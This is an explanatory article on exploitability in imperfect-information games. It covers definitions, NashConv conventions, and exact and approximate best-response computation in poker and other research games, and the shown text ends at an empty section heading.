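# Exploitability: estimating how badly an agent can be beaten from a finite pool of opponents

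## What exploitability measures

Exploitability, a concept from game theory, measures how much a fixed way of playing a game loses, relative to perfect play, against the opponent that does best against it. Developers of game-playing programs use it mostly for poker and similar two-player games, where a program can win nearly all its matches and still have a habit that one well-chosen opponent could exploit to win consistently. If nobody has built that opponent yet, the match record won't reveal the weakness. To measure the risk, an evaluator therefore has to ask how much the opponent best suited to beat the agent could win, whether or not that opponent exists.

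### From policies to a number

A *policy* (also called a strategy in game theory) gives a probability for each legal move in every situation a player can face. The *agent* is the policy under evaluation, and it does not learn or adapt while someone looks for ways to beat it. An *exploiter* is any opponent that someone uses, trains or searches for to beat the agent.

When players hide information from each other, a player cannot always tell which situation they are in. A poker player with a king, for example, cannot tell whether the opponent holds a jack or a queen, and so must play the same way in both cases. The positions a player cannot tell apart form one *information set*, and a policy assigns action probabilities to information sets, not to true positions.

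Two policies determine each player's *expected payoff*, which is the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities. Those probabilities depend on the policies and on any dice or cards. In a *zero-sum* game the players' payoffs always add up to zero, so with two players, one wins exactly what the other loses.

A *best response* is an opponent policy that earns the highest expected payoff against the agent. Its designer may use the agent's exact probabilities, but not the agent's hidden cards. For this reason, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), who train opponents to approximate best responses in *Approximate Exploitability*, do not let their search use the true position. At least one best response is always deterministic, because a mixture of policies earns the average of what those policies earn, and an average cannot exceed its largest term.

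A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies, one per player, from which no player can gain by switching alone. In two-player zero-sum games it comes with a stronger property, the minimax theorem, which Ganzfried (2026), in *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*, states as follows, with u₁ for player 1's expected payoff:

max over π₁ of min over π₂ of u₁(π₁, π₂) = min over π₂ of max over π₁ of u₁(π₁, π₂) = v₁

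The number v₁ is the *game value* for player 1, and player 2's is v₂ = −v₁. Player 1 has a policy that secures at least v₁ on average against any opponent, and player 2 has a policy that holds player 1 to at most v₁ on average. The value is zero when the seats are equally good. Otherwise, an agent in the worse seat loses on average even with perfect play, and that loss should not count against it.

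Exploitability therefore subtracts the game value. For an agent π₁ in seat 1:

exploitability(π₁) = max over π₂ of u₂(π₁, π₂) − v₂

Exploitability is how much more than the game value v₂ an opponent earns by playing a best response to the agent. Fujii (2023), in *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values*, and *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) both define it this way. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, define it from the agent's side as the game value v₁ minus what the agent earns against a best response. The two definitions give the same number because the players' payoffs and game values are opposites (u₁ = −u₂ and v₁ = −v₂). Exploitability is never negative, and is zero exactly when the agent secures the game value against every opponent.

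The same subtraction works for an opponent that is not a best response. An exploiter's *exploit score* is its expected payoff against the agent minus the game value for the exploiter's seat. A positive score means the agent earns less against this exploiter than perfect play would guarantee. If the seats are equally good, the agent then loses on average, but an agent in the better seat can still win on average despite a positive score. Exploitability is the highest exploit score any opponent could reach.

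### An agent that likes rock too much

Suppose an agent plays rock-paper-scissors with probabilities 0.5 for rock, 0.3 for paper and 0.2 for scissors. A win scores 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. At least one best response always plays the same move, so we can find it by testing just three opponents, one for each move.

| Opponent | Agent plays rock (0.5) | Agent plays paper (0.3) | Agent plays scissors (0.2) | Opponent's expected payoff |
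|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 0 | −1 | +1 | −0.1 |
| Always paper | +1 | 0 | −1 | +0.3 |
| Always scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 | −0.2 |

The game is the same for both players, so its value is zero and the last column gives the exploit scores. Always-paper is the best response, and the agent's exploitability is 0.3. The agent would lose about thirty points to always-paper over a hundred rounds.

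The rule about hidden information matters even in rock-paper-scissors. *OpenSpiel* (Lanctot, Lockhart and colleagues, 2019), a paper on a widely used software library of games and algorithms, describes it as a turn-based game in which one player writes a move on paper and lays it face down, and the other chooses without looking. All three possible notes belong to one information set. An opponent who peeked would earn 1 every round against any policy, so its score would not depend on this agent's mixture.

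Exploitability also depends on the payoff scale. Timbers and colleagues score chess as 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss. On that scale, always-paper averages 0.65 against the agent and the game value is 0.5, so exploitability is 0.15. The agent is as weak as before, but the number is different because thegap between a win and a loss is different. (Payoffs on this scale add up to 1 instead of 0, which makes the game constant-sum, and the theory still applies after subtracting the constant.) Poker has its own unit, thousandths of a big blind (a forced bet) per hand.

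### NashConv, and a factor of two

There is a practical snag in the definition. In a large game nobody knows the game value, and computing it is about as hard as solving the game. Evaluators get round this by measuring both seats at once. *NashConv* is the sum, over all players, of what each could gain by switching to a best response while the others stay put:

NashConv(π) = sum over players i of [ best-response payoff of i against the others − uᵢ(π) ]

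In a two-player zero-sum game the two uᵢ(π) terms cancel, which leaves the sum of the two best-response payoffs, without the game value. Johanson and colleagues reach the same sum from the poker practice of swapping seats after each hand, which gives a pair of hands value zero, whatever one hand is worth. They then divide by two to get a loss per hand.

A player's gain from deviating is a different quantity from the exploitability of that player's policy. With the rock-loving agent in seat 1 and always-paper in seat 2, always-paper is already a best response and can gain nothing. The agent loses 0.3 a round and could earn 1 by switching to always-scissors, so its gain is 1.3. The exploitability of the agent's policy, however, is 0.3, and that of always-paper is 1. The two gains and the two exploitabilities each add up to 1.3, as they must. To measure a single agent through NashConv, an evaluator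 puts that agent in both seats.

| Summary of the deviation gains | Agent in both seats | Agent against always-paper |
|---|---|---|
| Sum (NashConv) | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| Average per player | 0.3 | 0.65 |
| Largest single gain | 0.3 | 1.3 |

Researchers have published all three rows under the name "exploitability". *Virtual Double Oracle* (Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki, 2026) uses it for the sum. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the average, as do Lanctot and colleagues, Timbers and colleagues, and *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (2026). Ganzfried uses it for the maximum. He also gives a two-player version, the larger of the two policies' own exploitabilities, which yields 1 for the agent against always-paper, where his general formula yields 1.3. The confusion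 may persist because all these quantities reach zero at the same policies, the equilibria, so the differences don't matter to anyone who only wants to see a curve fall towards zero.

A paper's citations don't reliably show which convention it uses either. *Last-Iterate Convergence with Full and Noisy Feedback in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022) defines exploitability as the undivided sum, but for the measure it cites Johanson et al. and Timbers et al., who both divide by two. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) gives a single definition under the heading "Exploitability / NashConv". Some papers do convert between the two. *StratFormer* (2026) halves the NashConv figure that the OpenSpiel library reports, and *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel* (2021), a replication study, had to choose one measure because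 the original papers used one or the other.

The factor of two matters when someone compares exploitability levels. Leduc poker is a small research game with six cards, two each of jack, queen and king. Li and colleagues report an exploitability of 0.9074 for their best Leduc program. Timbers and colleagues report a NashConv of 4.78 for an agent trained with A2C, a general-purpose reinforcement learning algorithm. Halving that sum gives an exploitability of 2.39, about 2.6 times that of Li and colleagues' program, assuming that both teams played for the same stakes. Without the halving, the A2C agent would look more than five times as exploitable.

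The factor of 2 also appears in equilibrium guarantees. A set of policies is an ε-Nash equilibrium when no player could gain more than ε by switching policy. *Watermarked Game Solving via Perturbed Regret Minimization* (2026) averages the gains over the two players, so it describes a pair with exploitability ε as a 2ε-Nash equilibrium. The 2 is needed because one player may account for the whole gain, as when the agent plays against always-paper, where the average gain is 0.65 but one player could gain the full 1.3.

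### Why a match result is no substitute

Playing two agents against each other is much easier than finding a best response, but the result can fail to show which agent is less exploitable. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who picks each move with probability one third ties on average with a player who always plays rock. Always-paper beats always-rock in every round, so always-rock has an exploitability of 1, while the uniform player's is 0.

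The uniform player ties on average with every policy in the game, because any move against it is equally likely to win, tie or lose. This makes it useless as a test opponent. Equilibrium policies in general protect their own payoff but are not required to exploit an opponent's mistakes, and the uniform player is an extreme case. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* measures the payoff forgone as the gap between the best-response payoff against a given opponent and the game value. Against always-rock, the uniform player forgoes a full point per round.

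In most games a near-equilibrium player wins something from a weak one, since some mistakes lose against any opponent, but the amount it wins is a poor guide to how much a best response could win. Timbers and colleagues matched their A2C agents against policies from CFR+, an algorithm that approximates equilibria, over 1,024 games. In Leduc poker the A2C agent lost 0.72 per game, while best responses to it would have won 2.39 per game, over three times as much. In Liar's Dice, a bluffing game with hidden dice, the A2C agent lost 0.655, against a worst case of 0.79. The Liar's Dice match came close to the worst case and the Leduc match missed most of it, but an evaluator could not have known this from the match results alone. In both games the trained agent's worst case was slightly worse than that of a player who moves at random (4.78 against 4.74 in Leduc, 1.58 against 1.56 in Liar's Dice,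 all as NashConv).

Results against a common opponent can also rank two agents in the wrong order. Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, studied a seven-player board game in which an average player scores one seventh, or 14.3%. They trained a policy called Blueprint to imitate human play, then built two stronger agents on top of it. BRBot picks the move that does best if everyone else plays like Blueprint. SearchBot approximates an equilibrium for the current turn. Against six Blueprints, BRBot scored 69.3% and SearchBot 52.7%. But one BRBot against six SearchBots scored 11.1%, which is below average, while one SearchBot against six BRBots scored 17.2%.

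### More players, or payoffs that do not cancel

In a two-player zero-sum game, an agent with exploitability ε earns, on average, at least the game value minus ε against any opponent. The rock-loving agent, for example, loses at most 0.3 a round in expectation. This guarantee is the reason to care about exploitability. It fails in other games, although one can still compute the deviation gains and add them up.

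Suppose two drivers approach each other and each chooses a side of the road. Both earn 1 if they both keep left or both keep right, and 0 otherwise. When both keep left, neither can gain by switching, so NashConv is zero. But a driver who keeps left in a country where everyone keeps right earns 0. A NashConv of zero for a pair of policies therefore doesn't guarantee that either policy will do well with a different partner.

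With three players, deviation gains can fail to show how badly a player can be beaten, even in a zero-sum game. In one such game, three people each call heads or tails, and the odd one out, if there is one, pays 1 to each of the others. If all three toss fair coins, each has an expected payoff of 0 and nobody can gain by switching alone, so every deviation gain is zero. But if two of them agree always to call heads, the third, still tossing a coin, is the odd one out half the time and pays 2 each time, for an expected payoff of −1. Deviation gains don't capture this loss because they allow only one player to change strategy at a time.

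The same limit applies to the Diplomacy experiments. Gray and colleagues define exploitability as the average deviation gain over the seven players, and in practice they measure how well one newcomer can do against six copies of the agent. A newcomer trained against Blueprint reached at least 54%, and one trained against a fast imitation of SearchBot reached at least 42%, where an equal share would be 14.3%. These are lower bounds because a trained opponent may fall short of a true best response. The results are useful for judging an agent that many people might copy, but they don't show how SearchBot would fare if three of its neighbours joined forces against it, which is fairly normal in Diplomacy.

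The choice between a sum, an average and a maximum also matters more with more players, since the sum can be seven times the average. Ganzfried evaluates his policies by the largest single gain, but his algorithm minimizes the sum because it is smoother. In a three-player poker game with five cards, minimizing the sum reduced the largest gain to 0.0016, compared with 0.0236 when the algorithm minimized the largest gain directly.

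### What the worst case leaves out

Even in two-player zero-sum games, where the guarantee holds, players of very different strength can have the same exploitability. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess agent that loses to one particular line of play with an agent that always resigns. Suppose the strong agent is deterministic, so it always plays the same move in the same position. Because chess has no dice or hidden cards, an opponent who knows the losing line can repeat it and win every game. The agent that resigns also loses every game, so both agents have the maximum possible exploitability.

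When neither an agent's play nor the game's rules involve randomness, as in this example, a single weakness that an opponent can reach counts as much as having no defence at all. If the strong agent varied its moves so that the line was available in only one game in ten, the line by itself would win only a tenth of games. Chance events in the rules can dilute a weakness in the same way. Hardly anyone would call the two chess agents equally good, and Timbers and colleagues suggest also looking at how much training it takes to find the exploit.

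Exploitability also doesn't indicate how much an agent will win against opponents who play badly. Against an opponent who always plays scissors, the agent that favors rock averages 0.2 a round and the unexploitable uniform player averages zero, so the exploitable agent is the better entry in a tournament full of such opponents. Johanson and colleagues found a milder version of this in real poker programs. They computed the worst case for more than three dozen strategies in two-player limit Texas hold'em, and strategies with better worst cases did not always do better in tournaments.

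## Computing the best response exactly

In rock-paper-scissors, trying three opponents was enough to find a best response. Even slightly bigger games have too many deterministic policies to try one by one, because each extra information set multiplies their number. The standard calculation works backward from the end of the game and picks the best action at each information set separately, so it needs only one pass through the game.

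1. Fix the agent's policy. The agent's moves then behave like dice rolls with known odds, and the opponent faces a one-player problem.
2. For each true position, multiply together the probabilities of the chance events and agent moves that lead there. The product is the position's *reach probability*. The opponent's own moves stay out of it, because the opponent decides whether to make them.
3. At each possible end of the game, multiply the opponent's payoff by the reach probability.
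4. Work back towards the start. Where chance or the agent moves, add up the values of the branches. Where the opponent moves, add up each action's value over all the positions in the information set, and choose the action with the largest total for the whole set.

The value at the start of the game is the best response's expected payoff, and subtracting the game value from it gives the agent's exploitability. The method assumes that players never forget what they have seen or done.

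### A player who always calls

Kuhn poker is small enough that one can compute a best response by hand. Harold Kuhn devised it in 1950 as a poker game simple enough to solve completely. The deck has a jack, a queen and a king. Two players each ante 1 and receive one card. The first player may check or bet 1. If the first player checks, the second may check or bet 1. A player facing a bet can fold and lose the ante, or call, in which case the higher card wins 2. If both players check, the higher card wins 1.

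Suppose the agent acts second, calls every bet and never bets. The six possible deals each have probability 1/6. This agent plays all its cards the same way, so every reach probability is also 1/6. For each card the first player might hold, the agent could hold either of two cards.

| First player's card | Total value of checking | Total value of betting | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| King | 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/3 | 2/6 + 2/6 = 2/3 | Bet |
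| Queen | 1/6 − 1/6 = 0 | 2/6 − 2/6 = 0 | Either |
| Jack | −1/6 − 1/6 = −1/3 | −2/6 − 2/6 = −2/3 | Check |

The best response bets with the king, either bets or checks with the queen, and checks with the jack. It earns 2/3 + 0 − 1/3 = 1/3 per hand. Under optimal play, the first player loses 1/18 per hand, so the agent's exploitability is 1/3 + 1/18 = 7/18, or about 0.39.

That figure covers only the second seat. If the same agent sits first, always checking and then calling, a best response again earns 1/3. But the opponent has the better seat, worth 1/18, so the agent's exploitability in the first seat is 5/18. The average over the two seats is 1/3, which is half the agent's NashConv.

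The weights matter more when the agent's bets depend on its cards. In the equilibrium of Kuhn poker, an agent playing second answers a check by betting every king and a third of its jacks, but never a queen. Suppose the first player checks a queen and faces a bet. The position where the agent holds a king has reach probability 1/6, and the position where it holds a jack has 1/6 × 1/3 = 1/18. Calling is worth 2/18 − 2/6 = −2/9. Folding loses the ante in both positions and is worth −1/6 − 1/18, which is also −2/9. If the agent bluffed with half its jacks, the jack's weight would rise to 1/12, calling would be worth −1/6 and folding −1/4, and the best response would call.

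The calculation has to value this late decision before it can compare checking the queen with betting it. Against the equilibrium player, who also calls with every king and a third of its queens, checking the queen is worth −1/9 and betting it −1/6. The best totals for the king and the jack are 7/18 and −1/3. The best totals for all three cards sum to −1/18, which is the game value, so this agent's exploitability is zero.

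Implementations most easily go wrong in choosing one action per information set. A mistake here can let the opponent act as if it saw the agent's card, betting a queen into a jack and checking it against a king. Against the player who always calls, that opponent would earn 1/2 per hand instead of 1/3. The error is worse for good agents. An opponent who can see the hidden card earns 1/3 against the equilibrium player, whose exploitability would then appear to be 7/18 instead of 0, the same as the true figure for the player who always calls.

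### Poker with 10¹⁸ positions

The calculation visits each position once, which can still take years in a large game. Heads-up limit Texas hold'em is a two-player poker game with fixed bet sizes, in which each player holds two private cards and five shared cards appear during the hand. It has 9.17 × 10¹⁷ positions. In 2011, Johanson and colleagues estimated that one pass would take ten years on a machine that processed three billion positions per second. They combined four ways of saving time to cut this to about a day, without approximating anything. Before this work, nobody had measured the worst case of any serious competition program in this game.

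The largest speedup came from traversing a tree of public states. A *public state* is what an onlooker at a poker table can see, which includes the bets and the shared cards but no private cards. In each public state, a player can hold up to 1,326 different pairs of cards. The conventional method takes the opponent's possible hands one at a time and looks up the agent's betting probabilities for each, even though those probabilities are the same every time because the agent can't see the opponent's hand. Johanson and colleagues instead visited each public state once, carried forward a list of reach probabilities for all the agent's hands, and returned a list of values for all the opponent's hands. They estimated that this made the calculation about 110 times faster.

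They also sped up scoring the showdown. With five shared cards on the table, each player has 1,081 possible hands, and comparing every pair takes over a million steps. Sorting the hands by strength first takes far fewer steps. The program moves up the sorted list, keeping running totals of the probability that the agent holds a weaker, equal or stronger hand. The players can't hold the same card, so for each of the opponent's hands, the program subtracts the agent's hands that contain either card, then adds back the hand that contains both, which it subtracted twice. This gave the same result 7.7 times faster.

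Many deals also differ only in their suits, and treating them as one made the public tree 21.5 times smaller. This is valid only if the agent plays such deals identically. Finally, after the first betting round, play splits into 24,570 parts that share no later positions, so separate processors can solve them. Each part took about four and a half minutes, for a total of 76 days on one processor or just over a day on 72.

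### Match winners and their worst cases

Johanson and colleagues used this tool to measure seven programs from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition. Results are in milliblinds (thousandths of a big blind) per hand. The match column gives each program's average result against Rockhopper, the top-ranked entry, with a 95% confidence interval.

| Program | Result against Rockhopper | Exploitability |
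|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean.IRO | −3 ± 2 | 135 |
| Hyperborean.TBR | −1 ± 4 | 141 |
| GGValuta | −7 ± 2 | 237 |
| Rockhopper | 0 | 300 |
| GS6.IRO | −37 ± 6 | 318 |
| PULPO | −9 ± 2 | 399 |
| Littlerock | −77 ± 5 | 422 |

Littlerock comes last on both measures, but the two rankings mostly differ. Rockhopper finished first in the competition but fourth in exploitability, and two programs were less than half as exploitable as it was. Five programs had match results within nine milliblinds of each other, but their exploitability ranged from 135 to 399. PULPO had the second-worst exploitability of the seven, yet it won a separate event that rewarded total winnings against the whole field. Its designers had accepted larger worst-case losses in return for bigger wins against weak players, instead of aiming for an equilibrium.

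A player who always folds loses 750 milliblinds per hand, the average of the two forced bets, and human professionals aim to win about 50. So a perfectly informed opponent could have won more than half as much from PULPO as from a player who always folds. Johanson and colleagues thought an opponent was unlikely to manage this without knowing PULPO's complete strategy in advance.

Computing exploitability exactly also revealed faults in how people built these programs. The full game was too big to solve, so most teams solved a simplified version that treated similar hands as identical, then used the solution in the real game. Earlier work on a toy poker game had found that a finer simplification could make the result much more exploitable. In hold'em, Johanson and colleagues found that larger simplified games consistently gave less exploitable programs. But solving one of these games for longer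 eventually made the program slowly more exploitable in the real game, even as its exploitability in the simplified game kept falling. A developer who measured only the simplified game would have missed the problem.

In 2015, researchers at the University of Alberta presented Cepheus, a limit hold'em program that a best response beats by just under one milliblind per hand.

### Billions of positions in under two minutes

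For years after the hold'em result, most researchers who trained neural networks on games with hidden information still computed exact exploitability only in tiny games. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) lists the games that earlier papers had used for exact results, the largest of which had 24,576 information sets. For bigger games, those papers used matches or approximations. Rudolph and colleagues released a free package, exp-a-spiel, that computes exact exploitability in five much larger games. Four are versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex (a game about connecting opposite edges of a board) in which players can't see each other's pieces and discover one only by trying to play on its cell. In the "abrupt" versions, a player who does this also loses the turn.

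| Game | States | Information sets | Time for a best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice, two five-sided dice each | 236 million | 15.7 million | 11 s |
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 19.9 billion | 6.0 million | 27 s |
| Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 27.1 billion | 23.3 million | 27 s |
| Dark Hex, 3×3 | 19.1 billion | 6.1 million | 47 s |
| Abrupt Dark Hex, 3×3 | 29.3 billion | 27.3 million | 47 s |

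These times come from a 24-core machine with 256 GB of memory, where OpenSpiel's routine ran out of memory in all five games. In a smaller Liar's Dice game, OpenSpiel took 527 seconds and the new package took 0.45 seconds.

The speed comes from a compact way of writing the game, the *sequence form*. The package turns each player's policy into a list of numbers, one for each sequence of that player's own moves and observations, giving the probability that the player makes those moves. If x and y are the two lists and A is the table of payoffs weighted by chance, player 1's expected payoff is xᵀAy. The product Ay then gives the reach-weighted payoff of each of player 1's sequences against player 2's fixed policy. A pass from the end of the game backwards picks the best action in each information set, as in Kuhn poker. The table A would be too large to store, so the package generates its entries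 as it needs them. (The paper halves the sum of the two best-response payoffs in its main definition but leaves it whole in its description of the package, so a user should check which of the two comes out.)

At this speed, researchers can measure exact exploitability thousands of times. Rudolph and colleagues used it to test seven learning algorithms in 7,000 training runs. Three of the algorithms were policy gradient methods, which are general-purpose techniques that adjust a policy directly towards higher payoffs. Many researchers considered them unsuitable for games with hidden information. The other algorithms included specialised methods built on game-theoretic algorithms. The policy gradient methods generally reached the lowest exploitability. Matches between the trained agents gave a similar pattern, so exploitability and match results don't always disagree as they did in the poker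 competition.

The paper acknowledges limits to its comparison. Four of the five games are similar, the comparison included only one method from each specialised family, and every run stopped after ten million steps, when preliminary experiments suggested that all the algorithms were still improving. Dark Hex is also only a partial test, because the first player can force a win. No policy in the second seat can do worse than the game value, so all the exploitability comes from the first seat.

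Later papers also use these games, and they show the limits of exact computation. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a 3×3 board for Abrupt Dark Hex and two five-sided dice for Liar's Dice because its experimenters couldn't compute exact exploitability for larger sizes within their budget. Timbers and colleagues estimate that no-limit hold'em, where players choose their bet sizes, has around 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, which is too many for even a much faster computer to go through completely.

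When the agent is a neural network, the evaluator must collect its action probabilities at every information set, including ones it would rarely reach in play, before computing a best response. *NashDreamer* (2026) tests an agent that learns its own model of a game's rules. It queries the network at each information set of the real game, removes illegal moves, and computes best responses to the resulting table of probabilities. It uses the real game rather than the learned model because a best response in an inaccurate model may not be a best response in the real game.

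An exact best response may be feasible even when a game has too many histories to enumerate. In *How Much Due Diligence Before You Bid?* (Naboulsi, 2026), two bidders compete for a company after each receives eight noisy estimates of its worth. The auction has about 6.1 × 10¹⁴ possible histories, too many for a full walk through the tree, and Naboulsi treats exact exploitability as out of reach. But each bidder has only 1.68 million information sets, fewer than in any of the five games above, and the payoff depends only on the company's true worth and the two bids. An evaluator could therefore compute how often the agent makes each bid at each true worth, then score the opponent's six possible bids against those frequencies. This calculation seems modest, and evaluators should look for such structure before settling for an estimate.

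### Exact values as an answer key

Small games can show that a component is harmful. Li and colleagues computed exact exploitability for search programs that a language model had helped to write and that nobody had optimised for low exploitability. Adding a component that guessed the opponent's hidden information from its actions raised exploitability from 0.91 to 1.21 in Leduc poker and from 0.47 to 0.57 in Liar's Dice. They attribute the increase to the opponent's ability to act deceptively and cause the program to guess wrong.

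For someone facing a larger game, though, the main use of exact values is to check an approximate estimator on a smaller game where the true exploitability is known. Timbers and colleagues compared their trained opponents with exact best responses in Leduc poker and Liar's Dice before turning to chess and Go. Naboulsi made test agents of varying strength by mixing a near-equilibrium policy with random play in different proportions, then compared each agent's exact exploitability with the result from a trained opponent. The range of strengths matters because an estimator that finds nearly all of a random player's weakness may still miss the smaller faults of a good player. The test game should also resemble the large game in how it hides information, since success in one kind of game is weak evidence of success in another.

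## Searching for a best response in games too large to solve

An evaluator who can't compute a best response can still search for one. Because the agent's policy is fixed, this is a one-player problem, which is easier than learning to play the whole game well. Search programs and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error on rewards) both handle such problems without having to visit every position.

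The search can be useful even when it falls short. A best response earns at least as much as any other opponent, so for every exploiter π₂:

u₂(π₁, π₂) − v₂ ≤ exploitability(π₁)

Every exploit score is a *lower bound* on exploitability, whether the exploiter is a trained network, a hand-written rule or a person. This holds only if the exploiter follows the rules and can't see hidden cards, and the agent doesn't change during play. The bound applies to the exploiter's true expected payoff, and a score measured over a finite number of games can be above or below that payoff by luck.

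When the game value is unknown, evaluators run exploiters in both seats and add the payoffs, which gives a lower bound on NashConv. A copy of the agent that plays the original from each seat in turn earns a total of exactly zero, because its winnings in one seat cancel its losses in the other. If a search ends with a negative total, it has done worse than this copy, which requires no search.

A high score proves that the agent has a weakness, but a low score could mean either that the agent is sound or that the search was poor.

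### Local best response

In 2016, the leading no-limit hold'em programs finished close together in competition, and nobody could compute how much a best response would win from them. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) introduced *local best response*, an exploiter that needs little computation. It plays ordinary hands against the agent and chooses each move in four steps.

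1. Work out what the agent may be holding. At first, every pair of cards that the exploiter can't see is equally likely. Whenever the agent acts, the exploiter looks up how often the agent would do this with each pair, and multiplies the pair's probability by that number. If the agent raises with 80% of its aces and 20% of its sevens, a raise makes a pair of aces four times as likely as a pair of sevens.
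2. Estimate the chance of winning at the showdown, by dealing out every possible set of remaining shared cards and comparing hands.
3. Value each action by looking one move ahead. The exploiter allows for the agent folding immediately, but otherwise assumes that both players will check or call until the showdown.
4. Take the action with the highest value, or fold if no action is worth more than zero.

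Let w be the chance of winning and c the chips needed to stay in. Checking or calling is worth:

w × pot − (1 − w) × c

For a bet of b chips, let f be the probability that the agent folds, and w′ the chance of winning against the hands that don't fold. The bet is worth:

f × pot + (1 − f) × [w′ × (pot + b) − (1 − w′) × (c + b)]

Suppose the pot holds 10 chips, there is nothing to call, and the exploiter has a 40% chance of winning. Checking is worth 4 chips. Suppose a bet of 10 makes the agent fold 60% of the time, and the exploiter beats a quarter of the remaining hands. Betting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (0.25 × 20 − 0.75 × 10) = 5 chips, so the exploiter bluffs, even though it loses chips on average when the agent calls.

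The third step is the weak point, because the exploiter does not plan its own later bets. Against a player who always calls, a best response waits for all the shared cards, then bets its whole stack of 200 big blinds whenever it is more likely than not to win. It does this on half the hands and wins three-quarters of those bets, for an average profit of 50 big blinds per hand. Local best response won only 34, because it bet everything as soon as its chance of winning passed one half, even when later cards could still make it lose. When Lisý and Bowling made it check or call through the first two of the four betting rounds, it won 49.

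The same restriction mattered even more against real competition programs. The table gives winnings in thousandths of a big blind per hand, with 95% confidence intervals. A player who folds every hand loses 750.

| Program | Exploiter may only fold or call | 56 bet sizes, all rounds | 56 bet sizes, last two rounds only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 1048 ± 68 | 619 ± 117 | 5062 ± 152 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 721 ± 56 | 574 ± 125 | 4675 ± 152 |
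| Slumbot 2016 | 522 ± 50 | 763 ± 84 | 3763 ± 104 |
| Act1 2016 | 407 ± 47 | 2429 ± 134 | 3302 ± 122 |

A true best response never does worse with more options, since it can ignore them, but local best response can. Against both versions of Hyperborean, it won less with 56 bet sizes than with none. Making it wait until the last two rounds then multiplied its winnings from these programs by about eight. An evaluator who had tried only the settings in the middle column would have concluded that Hyperborean 2013's exploitability was at least 619, which is true but misses most of the weakness.

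Even so, the best results showed with 97.5% confidence that each of these programs had an exploitability above 3,180, more than four times what it would lose by folding every hand. In the 2016 competition, matches between the top three programs had average margins of at most 24. When the exploiter used only bet sizes that the Hyperborean programs were built to handle, it still won over 4,700 from each, so most of their weakness came from treating similar cards as identical.

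Lisý and Bowling then tested a program that distinguished every hand but planned for only four actions: fold, call, bet the size of the pot, or bet everything. Limited to those same actions, local best response lost 536 per hand. An exact best response with the same limits would have won 90, so the search missed a weakness in the program. When local best response could choose from 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds, it won 2,403 per hand.

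### Letting a network learn the exploit

Assuming that both players will check until the end only makes sense in poker, and every other game would need its own rule. Timbers and colleagues replaced the rule with a neural network that learns how much the exploiter can expect to win from a position. Their method, ISMCTS-BR, combines the network with *Monte Carlo tree search*, which judges moves by playing out many imagined continuations. The Go and chess program AlphaZero uses the same kind of search. At each turn, the exploiter does the following:

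1. Compute the exact probability of everything the agent might be hiding, as local best response does.
2. Draw one possibility according to those probabilities and play on from it in imagination. The agent's moves come from its policy. The exploiter tries moves that have done well so far or that the network recommends, along with some it has seldom tried.
3. On reaching a position that is new to the search, use the network's estimate of its value, and credit that value to the moves that led there.
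4. Repeat this hundreds of times, then choose a move according to how often the imagined games went through it.

Training then adjusts the network to predict the results of the exploiter's games and the choices its search made, which improves later searches. The exact probabilities in the first step are essential. Earlier versions of this search for games with hidden information didn't draw possibilities according to the agent's policy, so they wouldn't have reached a best response even with unlimited time.

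If the agent is slow to query, or returns only moves and not probabilities, the evaluator can train an imitation of it and search against that. The resulting exploiter may be weaker, but its score is still a valid lower bound on exploitability if it plays its scored games against the real agent.

In limit hold'em, results from a learned search can be compared directly with exact answers, which are known for some simple players. Timbers and colleagues reported results from their search in a 2020 preprint and new ones in the 2022 conference paper. All figures are NashConv, in thousandths of a big blind per hand.

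| Agent | Exact value | Local best response | Learned search, 2020 | Learned search, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 1500 | 1500 | 1500 | 1500 |
| Always calls | 2330 | 2310 | 1610 | 2270 |
| Plays at random | 8800 | 5690 | 8710 | 7960 |

Local best response found 99% of the weakness of the player who always calls, because the method's assumption describes that player exactly. It found only 65% against random play, because exploiting a random player takes planning several moves ahead. Between the two versions, the learned search improved from 69% to 97% against the caller and fell from 99% to 90% against the random player. The agents were the same in both years, so both changes came from the search.

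No method was best against every agent, so an evaluator should run several and keep the largest result for each agent. Every result is a lower bound, so the largest one is the closest to the truth. In this table it comes to about 99% of the exact value or better for all three players. (Keeping the largest of several noisy results introduces an upward error, but one far too small to explain differences of thousands.)

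Always calling and playing at random are crude strategies that ignore the cards. Timbers and colleagues ran a harder test on policies from ten iterations of CFR+, the equilibrium-approximating algorithm, in seven small games. The learned search recovered between 95% and 99.9% of the exact NashConv. Percentages become less useful as an agent approaches equilibrium, because a small absolute error is then a large share of the exact NashConv.

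The advantage of learning also depends on the opponent. In no-limit hold'em, the learned exploiter won 47.9 big blinds per hand from a player who calls half the time and otherwise raises, compared with 24.4 for local best response. But against a reconstruction of Slumbot 2016, it won only 1.259. That was more than local best response had won from the original Slumbot when free to bet in every round, but less than a third of the 4.02 it won when limited to four actions and not allowed to bet until the third round. An evaluator who ran only the learned exploiter, which is newer and needs far more computation, would have missed most of a weakness that was already documented.

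### Searches that come back empty

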